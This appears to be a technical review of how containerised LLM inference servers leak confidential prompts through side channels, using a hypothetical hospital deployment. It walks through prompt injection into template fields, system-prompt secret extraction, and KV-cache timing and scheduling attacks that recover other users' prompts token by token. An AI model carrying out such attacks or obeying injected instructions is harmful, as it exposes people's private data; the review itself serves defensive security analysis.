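# Side-Channel Leakage from Containerised LLM Inference: Do Container Isolation and Fixed Prompts Suffice?

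## What a container isolates and how an inference server handles a prompt

Organisations that want to use a large language model on confidential text often run it on machines they control, inside a container, which is a group of processes to which the operating system gives its own view of files, network and resources. Some also fix the wording of the prompt and let people fill in only a few blanks. They hope this will stop anyone from extracting the private text. But an attacker who cannot read the data can sometimes infer it from indirect signals, called side channels, such as how long the computer takes to answer.

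In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs a model in a container on a server with one GPU, the processor that does the model's arithmetic. Another container on the server runs an outside vendor's program for analysing scans, which uses the same GPU. Doctors and nurses reach the model through a form with a single field, the diagnosis. Software inserts the diagnosis into a fixed prompt, between about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of treatment guidelines and some 40 tokens of instructions on how to lay out the answer. Privacy is a real motive for hosting a model this way. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, a 2026 survey at a German university hospital, describes self-hosted systems as a secure environment that meets privacy rules for sensitive personal data.

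### What the container separates

A Linux container is a group of ordinary processes that the kernel, the core of the operating system, isolates from other processes. *Security Assurance Requirements for Linux Application Container Deployments* (Chandramouli, 2017), a report for the US standards agency NIST, explains the kernel features that provide this isolation. Namespaces give each container its own process list, file-system mounts and network stack. The vendor's program therefore cannot send a signal to the inference server, which runs the model, or attach a debugger to read the server's memory.

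Control groups cap the processor time, memory, network bandwidth and disk traffic that a container may use, so that one container cannot starve the others. System-call filters restrict the requests a program may make to the kernel, which leaves an intruder fewer kernel bugs to exploit. Chandramouli's attack model assumes an intruder who has taken over the application in one container and tries to take over the kernel or the container-management software. These features suit that threat, but they do little to hide the load that one container puts on the hardware. A program in a neighbouring container can still detect when the machine slows down, even if it stays within its own cap.

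All containers on a host share its kernel, so a single kernel exploit breaks the isolation of every one of them, according to *Container Security*, a Portland State University course page. Containers normally also share the larger processor caches (fast memories for recently used data) and the bus to main memory. The GPU driver runs in the host's kernel, so containers share the driver too.

*Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server* (Senges, 2026) describes a carefully isolated system that the security company Synacktiv built for its own confidential data. The container has no network interface. Requests pass through a proxy that accepts only approved addresses, then arrive through a local socket file. The server runs as an unprivileged user. Each project has its own GPU, and each of up to four users has a separate region of that GPU's memory.

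The driver remained a problem because NVIDIA's CUDA software needs a device file that manages memory across all the machine's GPUs, and every container that uses CUDA must be able to open it. Senges feared that an exploit there could reach the memory of every GPU. Replacing CUDA with Vulkan, another programming interface, removed the need for that file but slowed prompt processing by roughly 2 to 9 per cent. The containers still shared the kernel and a second, less dangerous device file.

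Many operators cannot afford a GPU for each project, but they can let containers take turns on one, which is called time-slicing. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* states that containers sharing a GPU this way have no memory or fault isolation from each other. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives a similar warning but considers time-slicing best suited to lightly used GPUs, such as those behind inference services that idle between requests. The hospital's form fits that description well. NVIDIA and AWS both point to an alternative called Multi-Instance GPU, which divides one chip into hardware partitions.

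A virtual machine is isolated at a lower level than a container, because it runs its own kernel on virtual hardware. Sandboxed container runtimes fall between the two. The best-known, gVisor, intercepts an application's system calls and handles them in a separate program, so the application has little direct contact with the host's kernel. Both approaches make it harder for code to break out, but gVisor's *Security Model* warns that any code on a machine may be able to exploit hardware side channels, whether it runs natively, in a sandbox or in a virtual machine. Some mitigations are applied on the host. For instance, Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* turns off hyper-threading by default on Intel machines, which stops two programs from running on one processor core at the same time.

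GPUs further weaken the case for these alternatives. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, gVisor passes GPU calls to the host's NVIDIA driver and adds no hardware isolation. Google Cloud tells customers not to combine its sandboxes with GPU time-sharing, and its lightweight virtual machines do not support GPUs. Other virtual machines can take direct control of a GPU. Senges thought this would probably isolate better than containers, but rejected it because it would perform worse and take more work to maintain.

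The container also can't keep one user's text apart from another's, because it isolates the inference server as a whole, and the hospital's doctors and nurses all send their requests to that server. The server's own code has to keep their text separate.

### From the form to the answer

When a nurse submits a diagnosis, the form's software inserts it into the template and sends the full prompt to the server. The server converts the text into tokens, each with a numeric code, and puts the request in a queue. A scheduler admits it once the GPU has enough free memory.

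A GPU works most efficiently on many requests at once, so the server processes them in batches. Most inference servers use continuous batching, which lets them add new requests to the running batch and drop finished ones after each step. In the basic version, the requests already in the batch pause while the GPU processes a new request's prompt. One user's long prompt can therefore delay the next word of another user's answer.

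The model then handles the request in two phases. *LLMs in Cloud*, a review of serving systems by Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), explains that a different hardware resource limits the speed of each. During prefill, the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so the limit is its computing power. During decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time. Each step has to read the model's parameters and the stored context from memory, so the limit is memory bandwidth.

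Operators track a delay for each phase. The first is the time to first token (TTFT), which runs from sending the request to receiving the first piece of output and includes any wait in the queue as well as prefill. The second is the time between later tokens.

Decode speed can depend on the text. Under speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one step. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, points out that the share of drafts that pass depends on how predictable the text is. Predictable answers therefore tend to come out faster. Most chat services also stream their output, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the words but normally leaves the size and timing of the packets visible.

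### The KV cache and prefix caching

To choose the next token, the model needs two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token before it. A server that didn't store them would have to recompute them at each step. For a text of n tokens, that means processing 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n+1)/2 tokens in total, or 500,500 for a text of 1,000. If the server stores the keys and values in GPU memory, in what is called the KV cache, it processes each token only once. The cache can take up a lot of memory. For the model that Senges describes, the parameters fill about 60 GiB, and space for one context of maximum length raises the minimum to around 70 GiB.

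Within a single request, the KV cache avoids repeated work. Prefix caching extends this saving across requests. If a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, those tokens have the same keys and values, so the server can reuse them.

To find a match, vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, cuts each prompt into blocks, by default of 16 tokens, and computes a hash for each: a short fingerprint that in practice no other input shares. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, writes the rule as a chain. If H is the hash function and t₀, t₁, … are the tokens, then

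$$h_0 = H(t_0,\dots,t_{15}), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1},\ t_{16j},\dots,t_{16j+15})$$

Each block's hash includes the previous block's hash, so a block matches only if every block before it also matches. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that before scheduling a request, the server hashes the prompt's blocks and reuses those it already holds, up to the first mismatch. The server stores only full blocks, so with blocks of four tokens, a prompt that shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one reuses two blocks, or eight tokens.

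In the hospital's prompt, the 2,000 tokens of guidelines fill exactly 125 blocks. If the diagnosis takes three tokens, block 126 holds the diagnosis and the first 13 tokens of the closing instructions, block 127 holds the next 16, and the last 11 do not fill a block. The prompts of two nurses share all 127 full blocks if they enter the same diagnosis, but only the first 125 if they enter different ones. With different diagnoses, block 127 still contains the same words in both prompts, but its hash depends on block 126, so it does not match.

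By default, the hash does not include anything that identifies who sent the prompt. Operators of vLLM can add a secret value, called a cache salt, so that different groups of users don't share cached blocks. After a request ends, vLLM keeps its blocks until it needs the space, discarding the least recently used first. It also stores full blocks that contain the model's output. On a quiet server, data from diagnoses made in the morning could still be in the cache that afternoon.

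A match shortens prefill and therefore the TTFT. Addagada measured the effect with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. With a shared beginning of 2,119 tokens, the TTFT was 149.6 ms when the server computed everything and 32.8 ms when it reused the cache. These figures come from the server's own counters. A remote user would see the same gap, with network delays added to both times.

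The template's layout determines how much of that gap depends on the diagnosis. In Addagada's test, each reused token saved about 0.055 ms. In the hospital's prompt, the right diagnosis adds two matching blocks, or 32 tokens, which would save less than 2 ms at that rate. If the diagnosis field were at the top of the prompt, before the guidelines, the right diagnosis would match 127 blocks and a different one would match none, a gap of about 112 ms. The saving per token also depends on the hardware. On an Apple M4 computer with a smaller model and different server software, Addagada measured 1,861 ms without reuse and 173 ms with it, for 781 shared tokens. At that rate, 32 tokens would save almost 70 ms.

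### Side channels and related failures

A side channel is an unintended signal from which someone can infer data they cannot read directly. *Beyond Data Privacy* sorts the known side-channel attacks on chatbots by the signal they use: the model's response time, traces of cache reuse, or the timing and length of network packets. Containers add further signals because they share processors and memory with other workloads on the same machine.

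Three other failures can expose the same text, and it helps to keep them apart from side channels because their remedies differ.

- In a direct leak, a bug or bad setting hands one person's data to another. Senges recalls a monitoring address in llama.cpp, another open-source inference server, that used to return users' prompts in full.
- A covert channel needs two cooperating parties. A tampered program in the hospital's container might delay its answers in a pattern that spells out patient data to an accomplice. The victim of a side channel does not cooperate and usually knows nothing about it.
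- In a container escape, code from inside a container gets to run on the host, which is how gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* defines the term.

Programmers can usually patch the bug behind a direct leak or an escape, but a side channel may persist even when every component works as designed. The cache hit that reveals a diagnosis also saves the hospital computing time, so closing the channel tends to increase the computing time needed.

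### Where an attacker can stand

What leaks depends on who is looking. Five positions cover the attacks in the literature, and the hospital could contain all of them.

| Attacker | In the hospital | What they can observe or do |
|---|---|---|
| Another user of the same server | A researcher who may send the model prompts in their own words | Choose whole prompts and time the answers |
| A program in a neighbouring container | The vendor's scan software | Measure the load on shared processor caches, memory and GPU |
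| A network observer | Someone with access to the cables or Wi-Fi between ward and server | Record the size and timing of encrypted packets |
| The host's operator | A system administrator, or a cloud company if the hospital rents the machine | Read the container's files and memory |
| A permitted caller of the template | A nurse who uses the form | Choose the field's content, then read and time the answer |

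The container mainly protects against other programs on the same host. It does not protect against the host's operator, who controls the kernel that enforces the isolation. Trusted execution environments are meant to do that, using hardware-protected areas whose memory the operator cannot read. The fixed prompt constrains the permitted caller, but it constrains the server's other users only if they must also go through the form.

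Addagada's attacker is another user of the same server who can send any request and time the first token of their own answers to the millisecond, but cannot read the machine's memory or see how long other people's requests take. A permitted caller can time answers just as precisely but has far less control over the wording of requests. One person can also occupy two positions, for example a nurse who is a permitted caller and is also on the ward's Wi-Fi.

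Attackers also differ in their aims. Reconstruction means recovering a text the attacker does not know, while confirmation means testing whether the server has processed a specific text the attacker has guessed. Addagada calculates that reconstructing one unknown block of 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 152,000 would require searching about 10⁸³ combinations. Confirming a guess takes a single request, if the timing is clear enough to read.

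A fixed template narrows the gap between confirming a guess and reconstructing a prompt, because an attacker who knows the template's wording has only the field left to guess. Addagada gives the example of an eight-digit account number, which has 10⁸ possible values. A diagnosis has far fewer. If the hospital's form accepts 5,000 diagnoses, an attacker who tests them all can reconstruct everything that staff have recently entered in that field. Each test would have to be read correctly the first time, since every guess puts its own blocks in the cache and a repeat would match those. The attacker also couldn't link the diagnoses to patients without knowing who was on the ward that day. If the field held a patient number instead, a single match would show that someone had just asked about that patient.

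## The argument that a sealed environment and a fixed prompt are enough

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) make a careful case for something close to the hospital's arrangement. They argue that a language model could act as a trusted third party, receiving secrets from people who distrust each other. The model would run in what they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment, where everyone has agreed beforehand on what may go in and come out.

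### A model as a trusted third party

The first example is an old puzzle from cryptography, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model and a prompt that has the model output "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise. They also agree that A and B must be 32-bit integers and that only the words "first" and "second" may leave the environment. Each then submits a number, and both see the one-word output.

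Cryptographers can already solve this puzzle without a third party, and Shumailov and colleagues accept that cryptography may be the better choice for small, well-defined problems, but they are concerned with messier ones. Suppose a regulator wants to check that a business protects its customers' data, but the business doesn't want to expose its secrets. They agree on a model and one prompt, which tells the model to answer YES only if the business stores private user data in a way that would endanger customers after a breach. The model can read the code and the database but can't change them, and it can output only YES or NO. A human auditor could answer the same question, but would then know the business's secrets.

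The proposal depends on three properties. The model must be stateless, meaning it retains nothing from the data it processes. Data must enter and leave by fixed paths, and the parties must be able to verify those paths, the model, the prompt and the limits on inputs and outputs. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model built into a chip that the parties have X-rayed and compared with its blueprints. The chip sits in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. A hardware procedure erases the chip's memory, and the model can answer only with a number from 1 to 10.

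A container provides much less. It gives callers no proof of which model or prompt is running, the host's operator can read its memory, and the server inside may keep parts of old prompts in its cache. In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues considered all three properties only partly achievable. They thought trusted execution environments (TEEs) could supply some of what was missing. But the versions on NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs had no mechanism to ensure statelessness, so operators would need burdensome workarounds such as switching the power off and on.

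The models of the time were also a weak point. In one test, Gemini-1.5-Flash was right only 35 per cent of the time when checking solutions to a graph-colouring puzzle. Models have improved greatly since, so this is now a smaller obstacle than the others. Side channels remain an obstacle, and Shumailov and colleagues list them as a limitation and expect that attackers could exploit them against their proposed environment. Their paper therefore supports the hospital's plan only if the hospital adds a good deal to its container and fixed prompt.

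### The four premises

The claim that a sealed environment and a fixed prompt are enough rests on four premises, and different evidence bears on each.

1. The environment emits nothing but the answer. Experiments on shared caches, batches and processors test this, as do recordings of encrypted traffic and measurements of commercial services.
2. Nothing persists after the answer. The relevant evidence concerns prefix caches, memory that a GPU has not cleared, and incidents in which one customer's data reached another.
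3. Callers cannot alter the prompt. The main threat is text in a field that the model treats as an instruction.
4. The answer carries little information. This depends on how many different answers are possible and how often a caller may ask.

If all four premises are true, a caller learns only what the answer reveals, which is little. All four are needed, because a one-word answer offers no protection if the time it takes to arrive reveals the same secret. Whether a system emits or retains anything extra depends on its particular hardware and software. The premises about the prompt and the answer can largely be tested by reasoning, starting with the answer.

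### How much an answer can reveal

Information theory sets an exact limit. If the environment can give m different answers, one run reveals at most log₂(m) bits, because a caller can tell at most m cases apart. A YES/NO answer carries at most 1 bit, and a number from 1 to 10 about 3.3. After N runs there are at most mᴺ possible sequences of answers, so

$$\text{information revealed} \le N \log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

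Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) prove in *Bits Leaked per Query* that the limit holds even if the caller chooses each input based on earlier answers. Halving the amount of information each run can reveal therefore doubles the number of runs an attacker needs.

To enforce the limit, an operator can put a small program between the model and the outside world. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes one that passes on approved answers and replaces anything else with a single fixed symbol. That symbol also counts as an answer, so a YES/NO service that sometimes shows an error message has three possible outputs, which can carry up to 1.58 bits.

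The millionaires' prompt shows how quickly the bits add up. Suppose the second millionaire's number, B, stays at 3,000,000,000, and the first may submit any value of A as often as they like. The range is 0 to 4,294,967,295, so they start in the middle, with 2,147,483,648. The answer is "second", so B is at least that large. They then try 3,221,225,472, the middle of the remaining range, and the answer is "first", so B is smaller. Each run of this binary search halves the number of possibilities, which falls from 2³² to about 4.2 million after ten runs and to one after 32.

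The environment worked correctly. It retained nothing, nobody changed the prompt, and it output only approved words. A cryptographic protocol that made the same comparison would be open to the same attack, because the comparison itself reveals the information.

B would leak far more slowly if the prompt asked only whether A and B were equal. Most runs would then rule out just one number, so finding B would take about two billion runs on average. This protection disappears when there are few possible values, as with the hospital's 5,000 diagnoses.

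The regulator is in a weaker position than the millionaire because the business supplies the input. Asking again about the same code should mostly produce the same answer, and each new version of the code gives the regulator at most one more bit. But if the model's answers vary from run to run, repeated questions could also show how close the case was.

Operators can cap the number of runs, but a stateless model cannot count them, so other software has to. That software also has to recognise callers who return under a different name or share their answers with each other.

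When working out m, the operator has to include everything the caller receives. Kaneko and Baldwin ran attacks on seven models, with goals such as extracting hidden instructions and bypassing safety rules. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token, needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's full written reasoning needed a few dozen. These attackers wrote their own prompts, so the figures don't transfer to a form with one field. Extra outputs can still increase the leakage from such a form, because a YES or NO returned with a confidence score can reveal more than one bit.

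The limit also doesn't measure harm. One bit is enough to reveal whether a named patient has HIV. The limit offers little protection when the answer is free text, as it is in the hospital. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 17.2 bits, so two tokens are enough to encode an eight-digit patient number.

### When the field contains an instruction

A fixed template stops callers from editing the words around the field. But the form's software joins the template and whatever is typed into the field into a single text, so the typed words can act as instructions to the model. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

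Web developers faced a similar problem with databases, where attackers typed commands into form fields. They solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that language models have no equivalent remedy. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data, so a job applicant could hide a line in a CV that tells a recruiter's model to approve it. David C thinks developers may never be able to prevent such attacks completely. He advises them to rely on ordinary software that limits what the system can do, whatever the model outputs.

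Telling a model to keep a secret is not a dependable safeguard either. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) got 296 of 363 models to disclose a code in their system prompts, although many of the newest frontier models did not disclose it.

Whether callers can alter the prompt depends on what the input field accepts. They cannot fit an instruction into a 32-bit integer, or into a choice from the hospital's list of 5,000 diagnoses if the server rejects anything not on the list. The server has to make this check because a caller can bypass a menu in the browser. If the field accepts free text, callers can add instructions to the otherwise fixed prompt.

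The damage an injected instruction can do depends on what else is in the prompt. In the hospital's prompt, the only private text is the diagnosis the nurse typed, so an injected instruction would reveal little. If the hospital's software also inserted the patient's full record to help the model tailor its advice, staff without permission to read the record could try to make the model repeat it.

Restricting the output helps up to a point. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, split an AI agent into two parts. One part reads untrusted text, such as product reviews, and may pass on only numbers, true/false values or choices from a fixed list. The other uses these values to decide what to do. A number can't contain a command, and in three case studies the success rate of injection attacks fell to zero.

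However, the part that reads the untrusted text can still be manipulated, and could report a score of 10 for a terrible product. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) calculate that if the output is a yes or a no, untrusted text can influence later steps by at most one bit. Their guarantee doesn't cover timing or the length of network packets.

Prompt injection threatens secrecy because it lets an attacker choose which bit the model outputs. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that rival research groups could submit their project ideas as text and receive a single true/false answer on whether they are competing. A dishonest group could instead submit an instruction telling the model to answer "true" if the other group's list mentions a particular protein. If the model complies, it answers the attacker's question instead of the agreed one. The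 log₂(m) limit still applies, but the attacker can get close to it on every run, even if the original question would have revealed very little.

A caller can also distort the result without injecting any instruction. *πCreds* (2026) describes a system in which a model inside a TEE reads documents from sources such as banks and hospital portals, then issues a credential based on a fixed prompt. The system can confirm that the documents are authentic, but people can still manipulate their own data within the rules of those sources and obtain a valid but misleading credential. For example, someone might borrow money just before the system checks their bank balance. This threatens the accuracy of the credential more than the secrecy of anyone's data.

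### Leaks from models inside a TEE

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working version of the environment that Shumailov and colleagues proposed and measured how much private information leaked through the answers. They ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU with TEE protection.

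The models performed three tasks. In one, people asked questions about somebody else's private document. In another, several parties each supplied a private set of texts and learned which categories their sets had in common. In the third, the models answered questions using a private database. A detection tool marked names, places, dates and contact details as sensitive, and Duddu and He counted the outputs that disclosed any of them, word for word or in disguised form.

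The test used two published methods to generate hostile queries. The attacker could refine the queries using the model's responses and already knew which details were sensitive, so it was a severe one. Two models leaked in at least 99 per cent of cases on every task, and the third in 49 to 80 per cent. The TEE could not prevent this because it protects data from outsiders who try to read the memory, and here the model put the data in its answer.

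Duddu and He then added two defences. The first was a form of adversarial training, in which an algorithm disturbed the model's internal activations in whatever way made a leak most likely, while the model learned to withhold the sensitive details anyway. The second was an output monitor, a separate model that read each answer before release and, if it found a leak, rewrote the answer without the sensitive details.

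| Task | Leak rate with no defence | With adversarial training | With training and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a private document | 59–100% | 12–21% | 1–3% |
| Categories shared by private sets | 49–100% | 9–13% | 2–4% |
| Questions to a private database | 80–100% | 4–23% | 0–3% |

The ranges cover the three models under hostile queries. Training alone sometimes increased leakage. When queries asked one model to describe or spell out sensitive details from the database, its leak rate rose from 67 to 89 per cent after training. Adding the monitor reduced it to 5 per cent.

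Two of the tasks let callers write their own questions, and all three returned free text, so the attacks don't show how a service would perform if callers chose from a menu and received only YES or NO. The task with private sets comes closer to a fixed prompt, because a preset instruction defines the question. Even without hostile queries, the undefended models disclosed private details in 6 to 21 per cent of their outputs on that task, so a fixed question did not prevent leaks when the model could answer in its own words.

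The low rates in the last column may understate leakage. Duddu and He describe their figures as a lower bound, since neither the defences nor the count covered details that the detection tool had missed. They also used Qwen3-8B as both the monitor and the judge of disguised leaks, so both could have missed the same disclosure. In separate tests, the monitor caught between 75 and 98 per cent of real leaks, depending on the task and the model.

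The defences slightly lowered the models' combined accuracy on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning, by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. Performance on the tasks themselves mostly stayed close to the original, but one model's score for finding shared categories dropped from 0.78 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The monitor had a larger effect on response time. Answering a question about a document took 2 to 3 seconds without the monitor and 10.5 to 11.8 seconds with it. If the monitor flagged the answer, rewriting brought the total to about 40 seconds. Because response time can reveal the length of an answer, Duddu and He made the model generate a fixed number of tokens every time. This does not hide the extra half-minute that a rewrite takes. Unless the operator also delays clean answers, a caller who waits 40 seconds can infer that the monitor found something sensitive in the first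 version.

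## Laboratory attacks on caches and batches shared between users

Suppose the hospital also lets two researchers write their own prompts for the model. One drafts notes about patients, and the other wants to read those notes. The container cannot isolate the researchers from each other, because both may use the server and their requests share its cache and GPU.

### Guessing a prompt token by token

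To test a guess, the attacker sends a possible beginning of the victim's prompt, asks for one token of output and measures the time to first token. A fast reply suggests a cache hit.

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, used this test to recover text they did not know. They attacked SGLang, an open-source inference server that can match prompts one token at a time, which lets an attacker find the first token, then the second, and so on. With a vocabulary of V tokens, recovering n tokens this way takes at most nV guesses, while guessing the whole text at once could take Vⁿ. For ten tokens and a vocabulary of 152,000, the maximum falls from about 10⁵² to 1.52 million. Using a language model to suggest likely next words reduces the number of guesses much further.

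The timing signal for a single token is small. Song and colleagues estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100 GPU needs 0.045 ms to process one token and less than 0.001 ms to load its stored keys and values. For the 70-billion-parameter model in their main tests, a miss adds about 0.45 ms. Ordinary GPU fluctuations can hide differences this small, so the researchers compared each guess with a control, a prompt ending in a rare token that the victim was unlikely to have used. With one comparison per guess, they detected 88 per cent of hits but mistook 10 per cent of misses for hits. With ten, the figures were 99 per cent and 0.3 per cent.

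Repeating a test is also unreliable, because a wrong guess enters the cache and would look right the second time. The attacker can clear the cache first, but this also removes the victim's text. Sending 15 unrelated requests of about 200 tokens each was enough to clear it in about five seconds.

Song and colleagues could accept that because they were targeting a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer places before every user's message. Sending the chatbot any message put those instructions back in the cache.

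They tried to recover 200 such prompts from a collection of more than 350,000, and used the rest to train a model that suggested the next token. They report a success rate of 89 per cent, averaging 5.57 guesses and 111 requests per recovered token. That rate is not the share of the text they recovered, because the attack gave up on a prompt after 80 failed attempts at one position. Even on its best 100 prompts, it recovered fewer than 12 tokens on average. The longest recovery was 81 tokens and took 10,260 requests. The main limit was the model that suggested tokens, since the timing test rarely failed.

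The researcher's notes would be a harder target. The attacker could not put them back in the cache after emptying it, so they would get only one clean reading per guess. If each reading independently detected 88 per cent of hits, the chance of detecting ten correct tokens in a row would be 0.88¹⁰, or about 28 per cent, before counting false hits.

### Reading the order of the answers

*I Know What You Asked*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, describes PromptPeek, an attack that exploits the order in which SGLang serves requests and does not depend on measuring milliseconds. SGLang's default policy at the time, longest prefix match, sorts waiting requests by how many of their opening tokens are already in the cache. The request with the longest match goes first, and a single extra matching token is enough to move a request ahead.

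Suppose the note begins "The patient was admitted", each word is one token, and the attacker has already recovered "The patient was". A language model on the attacker's own computer suggests "given", "admitted" and "seen" as the next word. The attacker also picks a very unlikely word, such as "purple", for a set of identical dummy requests. The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker sends enough dummies to fill the running batch, so that later requests have to wait. The server now has "The patient was purple" in its cache.
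2. The attacker sends the three guesses, followed by a second group of dummies.
3. The scheduler sorts the queue. The dummies and "The patient was admitted" each match four cached tokens, while the wrong guesses match three.
4. The answer to the right guess comes back between the two groups of dummies. The answers to the wrong guesses come back after both groups.

If all the guesses are wrong, they all come back last. The attacker then tries other words.

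Some later papers, including Abu Bakar's *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026), describe PromptPeek as a timing attack. The difference matters to an operator because switching to first-come, first-served scheduling would remove the signal that PromptPeek relies on, but the attack by Song and colleagues would still work.

Wu and colleagues tested PromptPeek on a model with 13 billion parameters on one A100 GPU. The attacker had an ordinary user's access, knew how SGLang scheduled requests and managed its cache, and ran a copy of the model to generate guesses. The table shows the results when the attacker knew nothing about the prompts beforehand.

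| Type of prompt | Recovered in full | Recovered in part | Not recovered | Average guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank prompts from an online marketplace | 56 | 102 | 22 | 212 |
| Prompts that give the model a role | 120 | 33 | 0 | 126 |
| Single instructions | 899 | 101 | 0 | 172 |

The paper's average success rate of 95 per cent includes partial recoveries. PromptPeek recovered 81 per cent of all prompts in full, but fewer than a third of the marketplace prompts, whose irregular layouts, emojis and typos made them hard to predict. Success rates rose to 98 or 99 per cent when the attacker knew the template or the text the user had put into it.

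A few difficult words account for a large share of the guesses. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it.

These counts leave out the dummies. Wu and colleagues recommend sending dummies both before and after the guesses, each time more than the server's maximum batch size, which was 16 in their tests. They sent one guess at a time when they measured these counts, so by that rule each guess would have needed more than 30 dummies. An operator who looked for unusual traffic would have a good chance of noticing.

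PromptPeek also has to finish before the server evicts the victim's text. In a simulation where each user sent 40 requests every three hours, it recovered nearly whole prompts with up to about 200 users. With more users, requests filled the memory faster and the attack recovered less. A hospital server with a few dozen users would be well within the range where the attack works. The attacker would not normally know whose prompt it was, although a patient's or colleague's name in the text could reveal this.

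### Training a model to guess better

*OptiLeak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same signal as PromptPeek but improves the guesses. The attacker knows the victim's general subject, such as medicine or finance, but not the exact wording. One example is a malicious hospital staff member.

They first trained a small open model on text from the victim's field. They then looked for words that the model still ranked low, because these were often the specialist terms that reveal the most. For example, the model ranked "skin" only 478th after "Patient presents". In a second round of training, they taught the model to rank such words above its confident but wrong guesses.

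The table gives the average number of requests needed to recover one token with a 3-billion-parameter model. MedQA and PubMedQA contain medical questions, and FinanceBench contains financial ones.

| Text under attack | No extra training | Trained on the same collection | Trained on the other medical collection | Trained on financial text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 42.0 | 21.6 | 30.3 | 51.9 |
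| PubMedQA | 628.5 | 208.7 | 484.4 | 966.6 |
| FinanceBench | 240.8 | 19.3 | – | 19.3 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that training reduced the number of requests 12.48-fold, but that result is for FinanceBench, where the wording was most consistent. On the medical collections, the reduction was about two- or threefold. Training on the wrong field made the attack worse.

The improvement matters if the operator limits how many requests a user may send. With a limit of 1,000 requests per prompt, the share of successful attacks rose from 37 to 55 per cent on MedQA, from 3 to 31 per cent on PubMedQA and from 2 to 90 per cent on FinanceBench. Models with 7 or 14 billion parameters did no better than the small one, so the attacker does not need expensive hardware to generate guesses.

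### Larger blocks and busier servers

All three attacks need a server that can match single tokens. Because vLLM matches only full blocks, an attacker who gets 15 tokens of the first block right and one wrong learns no more than if all 16 were wrong. The attacker would have to search the 10⁸³ combinations that Addagada calculated, so token-by-token recovery of free text does not work on vLLM with these settings. Wang and colleagues suggest that their method would extend to vLLM because vLLM matches individual tokens, but according to its documentation it matches only full blocks.

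Song and colleagues simulated a milder version of the same restriction. When the server required at least four new tokens to match at once, the share of tokens they recovered fell from 91.5 to 49 per cent. The average number of requests per token, including failed attempts, rose from 215 to 471.

The protection depends on the block size, which has sometimes been smaller than 16 tokens. In *APC Slowdown with block-size=1*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user who ran DeepSeek v3 with an AMD software package reported that the package supported only one-token blocks. Large blocks also give little protection to text that an attacker can mostly predict, because someone who knows a prompt's template may be able to guess a whole block, as in an attack called InputSnatch.

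SGLang stores its cache as a radix tree, in which prompts share a path until their tokens first differ. This allows finer matches than vLLM's blocks, although operators can set a larger unit. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, describes a redesigned cache that still keeps shared prefixes in a radix tree, so token-by-token attacks remain a concern. But Song and colleagues ran their attacks on version 0.3.0, from 2024, so their success rates may not apply to current versions.

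Other users' traffic also makes timing harder to read. Abu Bakar measured this on a vLLM server that real users were using at the same time. The test sent pairs of requests, one before the server had cached a text and one after, and recorded how often the second was faster. With only the real users' traffic, this happened in 79 per cent of pairs. When two added programs sent a steady stream of requests, it fell to 63 per cent, where 50 per cent would be chance. Abu Bakar also calculated the size of the signal as

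$$d = \frac{\text{average time for a miss} - \text{average time for a hit}}{\text{typical variation in the times}}$$

This fell from 0.78 to 0.21. The cache still saved time, but the variation was now much larger than the saving. Going from two added programs to eight made no statistically clear difference.

An attacker can repeat the test and take the majority result, but this helps much less on a busy server. In another of Abu Bakar's experiments, when there was no added traffic, nine repetitions raised the success rate from 70 to 90 per cent. When added requests overlapped with about 60 per cent of the measuring time, nine repetitions raised it only from 53 to 56 per cent.

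*CacheSolidarity* (2026) also found that the gap between hits and misses depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model and the GPU, and disappears under heavy load. Abu Bakar does not claim that load is a defence, and an operator should not treat it as one, because the hospital's server is probably quiet at night and the attacker can wait until then. The two tests on SGLang were inconclusive, partly because another workload was using the same GPUs throughout.

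### Caches that match by meaning

A prefix cache requires identical tokens, whereas a semantic cache looks for an earlier request with a similar meaning. It converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares that list with those of stored requests. If the similarity exceeds a threshold (0.8 by default in the open-source program GPTCache), the system returns the stored answer without running the model.

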